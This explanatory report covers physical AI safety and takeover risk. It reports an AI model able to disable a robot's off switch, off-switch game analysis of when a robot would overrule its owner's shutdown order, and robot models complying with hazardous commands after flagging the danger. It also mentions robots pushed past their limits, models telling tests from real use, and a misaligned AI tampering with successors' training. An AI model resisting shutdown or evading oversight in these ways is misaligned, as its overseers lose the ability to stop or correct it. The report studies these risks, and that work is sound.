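It would be safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before the power goes off. But kneeling takes working sensors, motors and software, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the stop button. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds even if the robot is still standing, if they accept that it will sometimes fall.

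A robot can still be dangerous after it falls. At the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, a humanoid lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and kept jerking, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off, according to a column in Mint. The columnist wants home robots to have a hardware switch that works without Wi-Fi and even if the robot doesn't respond to commands, though someone would still have to get close enough to press it.

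The AI must also be unable to disable the switch, which the model in Palisade's robot-dog test could do. Software can't override a switch that cuts the battery directly, but Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove physical safeguards too. Today's robots have clumsy hands, so this is a distant worry, but it will grow as robots learn to do repairs.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

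Software can check for dangers that a force limit misses. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers of protection, in which the AI reasons about safety before it acts and simpler systems handle problems such as collisions. Google reports that its newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume work only once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that a similar feature in earlier models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

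A second AI can also check the first. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They haven't built the whole system, but they tested the checking step on commands from seven dangerous driving situations. Without written rules or extra prompting, the checker caught five of the seven, and the best versions caught all of them. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored perfectly.

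In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put three gates around the model that plans a robot's actions, after finding that leading models could cause harm when controlling robots. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, dropped a phone into water. The planner and the gates all use the same safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but a hazard that the policy doesn't cover could get past all three.

Checks have to be very reliable because robots make so many movements. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. A checker that caught 90 per cent of those would miss ten. It would probably catch fewer if it used the same cameras and had learned from the same data as the planner.

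### Asimov's laws and written rules

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known rules for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov mostly used his laws of robotics to write about rules that go wrong, though people sometimes cite them as a design for safe robots. In *Runaround* (1942), a robot on Mercury is sent to fetch a material that the human crew urgently needs. The place is dangerous for the robot, so its rule to obey orders conflicts with its rule to protect itself, and it runs in circles. It recovers only when a man deliberately walks into danger, because the First Law, which requires it to protect humans, overrides the other rules. In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the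 machines that manage the world economy conclude that they must stay in charge to prevent harm to humanity.

The order of the laws also creates a problem for an off switch. A robot would normally have to obey a command to shut down, because obedience ranks above self-protection. But if it believed that shutting down would allow people to come to harm, the First Law would require it to refuse.

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build laws written in English into robots. Language models have made this possible, and Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well it works. They built a benchmark called ASIMOV, partly from hospital injury reports and partly from photos taken by robots and people doing everyday tasks. An AI model suggested a dangerous change to each photo, such as adding a small child, and an image generator edited the photo to show it. The AI model then wrote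 good and bad instructions for the scene, and people voted on which were undesirable.

The researchers measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the human votes when it was given different rules. To imitate a compromised model, they also told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still following its rules.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad reversed |
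|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 AI-written rules, each amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The comparison with the model without rules is rough, because that model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others judged whether it broke a rule. Still, detailed rules helped much more when the model's own judgement was bad. A well-meaning model and a hostile one would interpret "do not leave the fenced area" the same way, but "do no harm" depends on what the model counts as harm.

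The best set of rules runs to about 298,000 characters, as long as a short novel, which makes it slow to use and hard for people to review. It grew because an AI kept looking for cases where a rule failed and adding exceptions. The First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. In a live trial with a different set of rules, the system forbade someone to cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no set of rules is perfect and that a robot will always need common sense to apply them.

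### Why a safe chatbot can be an unsafe robot

A model that can recognise danger in a quiz may still act dangerously. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in simulated homes, AI systems rejected only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions. Newer models refuse far more often in conversation, but this improvement doesn't reliably carry over to robots.

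Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful instructions, first as text and then while the models controlled a pair of robot arms. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and putting a "black brick", actually a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. The six models that also controlled real arms refused 72 per cent of the text requests but only 18 per cent of 612 trials with the real arms. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials with real arms.

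Misidentifying objects was the most common cause on the real robot. But in simulation, providing a list of the objects didn't make refusals more common, so misidentification can't be the whole explanation. The robot followed the burner instruction in 174 runs, and the model's output never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in any of them, although the same models' text responses do mention these dangers. The test has only five tasks, each with one wording, and one of the tasks, stabbing a doll, doesn't harm anyone.

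*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether a model would carry out ordinary requests that were dangerous only because of something in the scene. In one of the eleven tasks, the model was asked to put anything that needed cooling into a laboratory fridge meant for chemicals, and one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture. Each task came in six versions, ranging from a question about an imaginary robot to full control of a simulated arm. In every version, the model had the information that revealed the hazard. If it refused, a scripted operator insisted up to three times. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model carried out the dangerous action.

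| Model | In chat | Controlling the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models together | 14% | 47% |

The first three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three showed no measurable increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent across the six versions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10 per cent.

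These results seem to contradict those of Sun and colleagues, who found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused far less often once they controlled a robot. But Sun and colleagues counted refusals, while Alt counted dangerous actions that the robot completed, so a failed attempt would count against a model only in the first test. Alt's models also used ready-made commands such as "pick" and "pour", while most of Sun's had to work out each gripper or joint position. That extra work may have left Sun's models less capacity to consider the consequences, but neither experiment tested this.

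In 73 per cent of Alt's unsafe attempts, the model flagged the hazard before going ahead, so a robot that can describe a danger won't necessarily avoid it. Models also gave in to the operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

The models that produce a robot's movements offer little extra protection. In a test described in *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), thirteen such models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1, rarely kept still in hazardous situations. Training can help. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers taught a movement model called π0 to refuse, and on a real arm its completion of hazardous tasks fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while its success at safe tasks stayed about the same. But the hazardous tasks closely matched the safe ones the researchers had chosen, and nobody can list every danger in a house in advance.

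A robot may have to ask a question, do the job more carefully, recover from a problem or call a person instead of refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests such decisions in 1,632 tasks. The best reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a completely correct decision in 56.1 per cent of the single-scene tasks and 61.5 per cent of the longer ones.

ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for help when it is unsure (Google DeepMind, 2026). *ARC* (2026) reasonably objects that passing such a test doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) also report in *Embodied AI* that outsiders have got AI-controlled robots to ignore their limits.

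### Would a robot leave its off switch alone?

An AI system whose only goal is to complete its task gains from disabling its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a robot an incentive to leave the switch alone. In the paper's model, the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

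Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the owner always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. The three choices are worth

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2 \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{defer: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot does best by deferring, because the owner's decision tells it something it didn't know. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

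$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

This is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4, so the robot prefers to act alone. If the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that favours acting will defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure would therefore overrule anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time.

A robot can sometimes be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For adults, their result suggests building robots that are unsure what people want and treat an order to stop as evidence about it. But a robot with too much doubt is less useful because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and this problem gets worse as it has more actions to choose from.

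The main criticism is that the robot defers only while it is unsure. As it learns more about its owner, it has less reason to listen, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "fully updated deference". The robot can also be confident and wrong, which is when an off switch matters most. If faulty training made it 99 per cent sure of an action that was good only 60 per cent of the time, it would ignore an owner who was right 98 per cent of the time.

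Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot able to learn about people's wishes in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other kinds of belief and human error, because the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the shutdown command works like an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. That is closer to what people expect from a stop button, but somebody would still have to train a real robot to value the command that way.

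### Stopping thousands of robots at once

A company that runs an AI model in its own data centres can withdraw it quickly. Robots are harder to stop because they are scattered across homes, warehouses and hospitals, and some run their AI on board. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may mean sending people to all these places.

Suppose a maker orders 100,000 robots to stop and 97 per cent receive the message. A team of 100 technicians, each visiting six robots a day, would need five days to reach the other 3,000. Robots that do stop can also cause harm. If one in a thousand is supporting a patient or holding a pan of hot oil, the order creates 97 emergencies at once. Each robot would need a safe way to finish or hand over what it was doing.

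A permanent connection to every robot would make a remote stop more reliable, but Alt and colleagues warn that it would also create security and privacy risks. An intruder who took over the connection might be able to command the whole fleet. A separate channel that could only stop robots would limit the damage, but an intruder could still use it to shut down every robot in a hospital.

Owners may also be unwilling to stop their robots. A hospital that still has enough nurses can do without its robots for a week, but if it has let most of its nurses go, switching off the robots could kill patients. Managers will then hesitate even when they have good reason to worry.

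### Standards and laws

ISO revised its main safety standard for industrial robots in 2025. A separate standard is being prepared for robots that have to balance actively, which include most humanoids, but makers are not waiting for it. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within about 18 months and reports that the standards are far from ready.

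The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires protection against tampering as well as collisions. Machines whose behaviour changes through learning must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. These rules would help against a single robot that exceeded its limits. But products are assessed one type at a time, and the regulation does not limit how many robots one company or AI system may control.

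The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including a way to halt them safely. Alt and colleagues think most advanced physical AI will count as high-risk, but see no good technical way yet to meet the Act's monitoring and oversight requirements. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, such as AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts military systems. Its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are more relevant to the risk of a takeover, because their code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess, but they apply to the models rather than to fleets of robots.

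Perlo and colleagues find that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules overlap in confusing ways, and that current robot rules suit machines with fixed behaviour better than ones that keep learning. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules. Barez adds that nobody knows whether the user, the robot's maker or the AI company would have to pay for an injury, and that companies will favour speed over caution until the law is settled. Clear liability would help prevent injuries, but a company couldn't pay compensation after a takeover.

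### Limits on robot armies and robot factories

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control. The talks are mostly about protecting civilians and keeping humans responsible for attacks. A ban would also make coups and takeovers harder, because soldiers could still refuse an order. But the ban would achieve little if one officer had to approve hundreds of targets an hour without time to look at any of them.

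A stricter rule could cap the share of robots in an army or forbid their use against a country's own population. Governments could also buy robots from several makers with separate software, so that one hidden flaw or disloyal engineer couldn't give someone else control of the whole force. The military argument against these measures is that a rival might not accept the same limits.

Limits on robot production would help keep AI dependent on people. Governments could require a licence for any plant where robots build robots, and require that people keep making some part every robot needs, such as precision reducers or motor controllers. People could then slow the growth of the robot population by withholding that part, though existing robots would keep working until they wore out.

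Inspectors would have to be quick, because the number of robots could double between annual inspections, or grow sixteenfold if it doubled every three months. A country that wanted faster growth could also refuse to sign, so the limit would work best if the countries that make the scarcest robot parts agreed to it before others learned to make them.

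## How likely specialists think a takeover is

In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, about half of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of power. The question didn't mention robots or say how this would happen, so the answers are only a rough guide to how likely researchers think a takeover is. Other specialists reject the idea of a takeover entirely, and nobody can reliably check any of these estimates.

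### What AI researchers answered

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest. Respondents answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the team emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

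For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18 per cent, because some people gave very high numbers. About a quarter of respondents said 25 per cent or more. The question is broader than takeover, because it covers not only machines that rule over living people but also a plague that terrorists design with AI's help.

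The same researchers worried more about ordinary harms. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with the wrong goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about other harms, but someone who took that figure literally would probably rank extinction higher.

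### Two dates for nearly the same thing

AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
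| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap between them, since both questions are about what is possible. TheZvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both questions also include physical work.

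AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) point out that the two groups got slightly different questionnaires. The occupations group first had to estimate dates for several particular jobs, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may also remind people of awkward details that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

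Either date could be off by decades, and quoting 2042 without 2098 misrepresents the survey. The trend is more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same between surveys and both dates moved earlier each time.

### A panel that forecasts AI's use and effects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for numerical predictions every month. The institute also surveys the general public. Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

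These forecasts don't estimate when robots could replace people. The share of assisted hours includes time when an office worker gets help from a chatbot, and a technology can transform a century without taking over all physical work. Cotra's and Lee's estimates for self-sufficient AI are more relevant, but they are two people's opinions.

The choice of experts also matters, because the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio.

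### Official assessments and the summer of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most authoritative official assessment, and drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It concluded in February that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but that relevant abilities, such as working independently, were improving. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research.

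In May, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore and reached a consensus on priorities for safety research. The consensus did not cover how likely a takeover is. They described AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for testing and an early warning of loss of control. They added that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and that people may struggle to check whether that supervision works.

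Bengio and colleagues published their assessment five months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Singapore meeting took place two months before it, so neither can show whether the attack changed official opinion.

Individual researchers later spoke more bluntly. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

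In a poll of 103 researchers in early October, 30 per cent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how much researchers' views changed over the summer.

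### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. They think it may change society enormously, but over decades and under human control. Narayanan was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, and Kapoor was one of its writers.

Some specialists expect slow adoption of AI because organisations have to change before they can benefit from a new technology. Electricity took nearly forty years to make a clear difference to factory productivity, since owners first had to rearrange their plants around it. Hospitals and power companies have even more reason to be slow, because their mistakes can kill people. An AI system would have to perform well on less important decisions before anyone gave it important ones.

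Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would bring overwhelming power. They argue that human power comes mostly from technology, and that people will have AI tools too. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

Finally, they think people can control AI without first making it obedient. Companies can limit what a system can access, monitor and audit it, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

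*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the *AI 2027* team, points out that many doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to change. It also argues that outside controls would probably not hold a system much more intelligent than its operators. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using it every week. But asking a chatbot for advice is very different from putting it in charge. The argument for slow adoption is strongest for robots, which need factories, repairs and often permits.

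In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI beat world-champion debaters, which counts somewhat against the prediction about persuasion. But changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

The July attack supports both sides. Ordinary monitoring and better network barriers might have stopped it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. But OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off, and a company in a hurry may not use good controls even when they exist.

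### The argument for an intelligence explosion

AI could also become dangerous inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adopted it. More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, take this possibility seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). They argue that AI might speed up its own development until years of progress took months. They focus on software because a company can start using a better program almost at once, while chips and factories take years.

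If AI became as good at research as the best people and cost the same to run as it does today, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Those AI researchers would find ways to make AI cheaper and better, so the same computers could then run more of them. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones.

Chan and colleagues use a number *r* to describe which effect is stronger. In a simple version of the calculation, *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. So the time for one doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is

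$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. If *r* is 1.5, each takes 21 per cent less time than the last. In that last case, if the first doubling took four months, ten would take about a year and a half, and progress would by then be ten times as fast. Estimates for three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, but they rely on limited data.

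Other obstacles could stop the acceleration even if *r* is that high. Large training runs can take three months or more, and experiments need chips as well as ideas. Chan and colleagues say that an explosion through software alone seems impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether that is necessary. They also acknowledge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion.

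AI companies are handing a lot of work to AI. By November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools, and OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These figures measure how much work AI does, but not how good its ideas are. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its co-authors predicted what would hold an AI agent back if it fell short of the highest standard. Seven named creativity and judgement, and only one named carrying out the work. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman writes that programs that improve their own code don't by themselves prove that general intelligence can keep accelerating.

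Opinions also vary with where people work. In Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see the newest systems first but also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

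An intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely because people would take less part in the research and might lose the skill to notice faults. A misaligned system could also tamper with the training of its successors. None of this would produce a robot, however, and Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. They and Narayanan therefore partly agree about the physical world, and disagree mainly about how dangerous AI could become before it affects it.

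### How far to trust the percentages

Small changes in wording can produce answers that contradict each other. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others only about cases in which people had failed to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second question covers only some of the disasters included in the first, so its answer shouldn't be higher. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that different versions of the question gave similar answers. That is a fair defence if the aim is to learn whether researchers think the risk is negligible, but not if it is to learn whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

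Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. A reader raised this objection to the 2023 survey under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Suppose that the tenth who replied gave an average of 18 per cent and the rest would have given 5 per cent. The average for everyone invited would be

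$$0.1 \times 18 + 0.9 \times 5 = 6.3\ \text{per cent}$$

Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. This is some reassurance, but they could compare groups only by known characteristics, which did not include the opinions of people who never answered. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The 2024 survey probably included too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those researchers publish less than they used to.

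An event at Harvard University shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the event began, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. The audience was not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and the question's wording also differed slightly from the survey's.

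The biggest problem with estimating the chance of a takeover is that there are no past takeovers to count. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but takeover estimates can't be checked this way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers think standard methods of calculating risk can't deal with loss of control at all. Hinton called a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

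The figure of 10 per cent comes up suspiciously often. It is Hinton's estimate and the survey's median, and Hubinger and Carlsmith both say "more than 10 per cent". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts also gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses within five years without better safeguards. A loss of $100 billion should be far more likely than the end of humanity, even over a shorter period. Many people may say "10 per cent" when they mean that something is unlikely but too serious to ignore.
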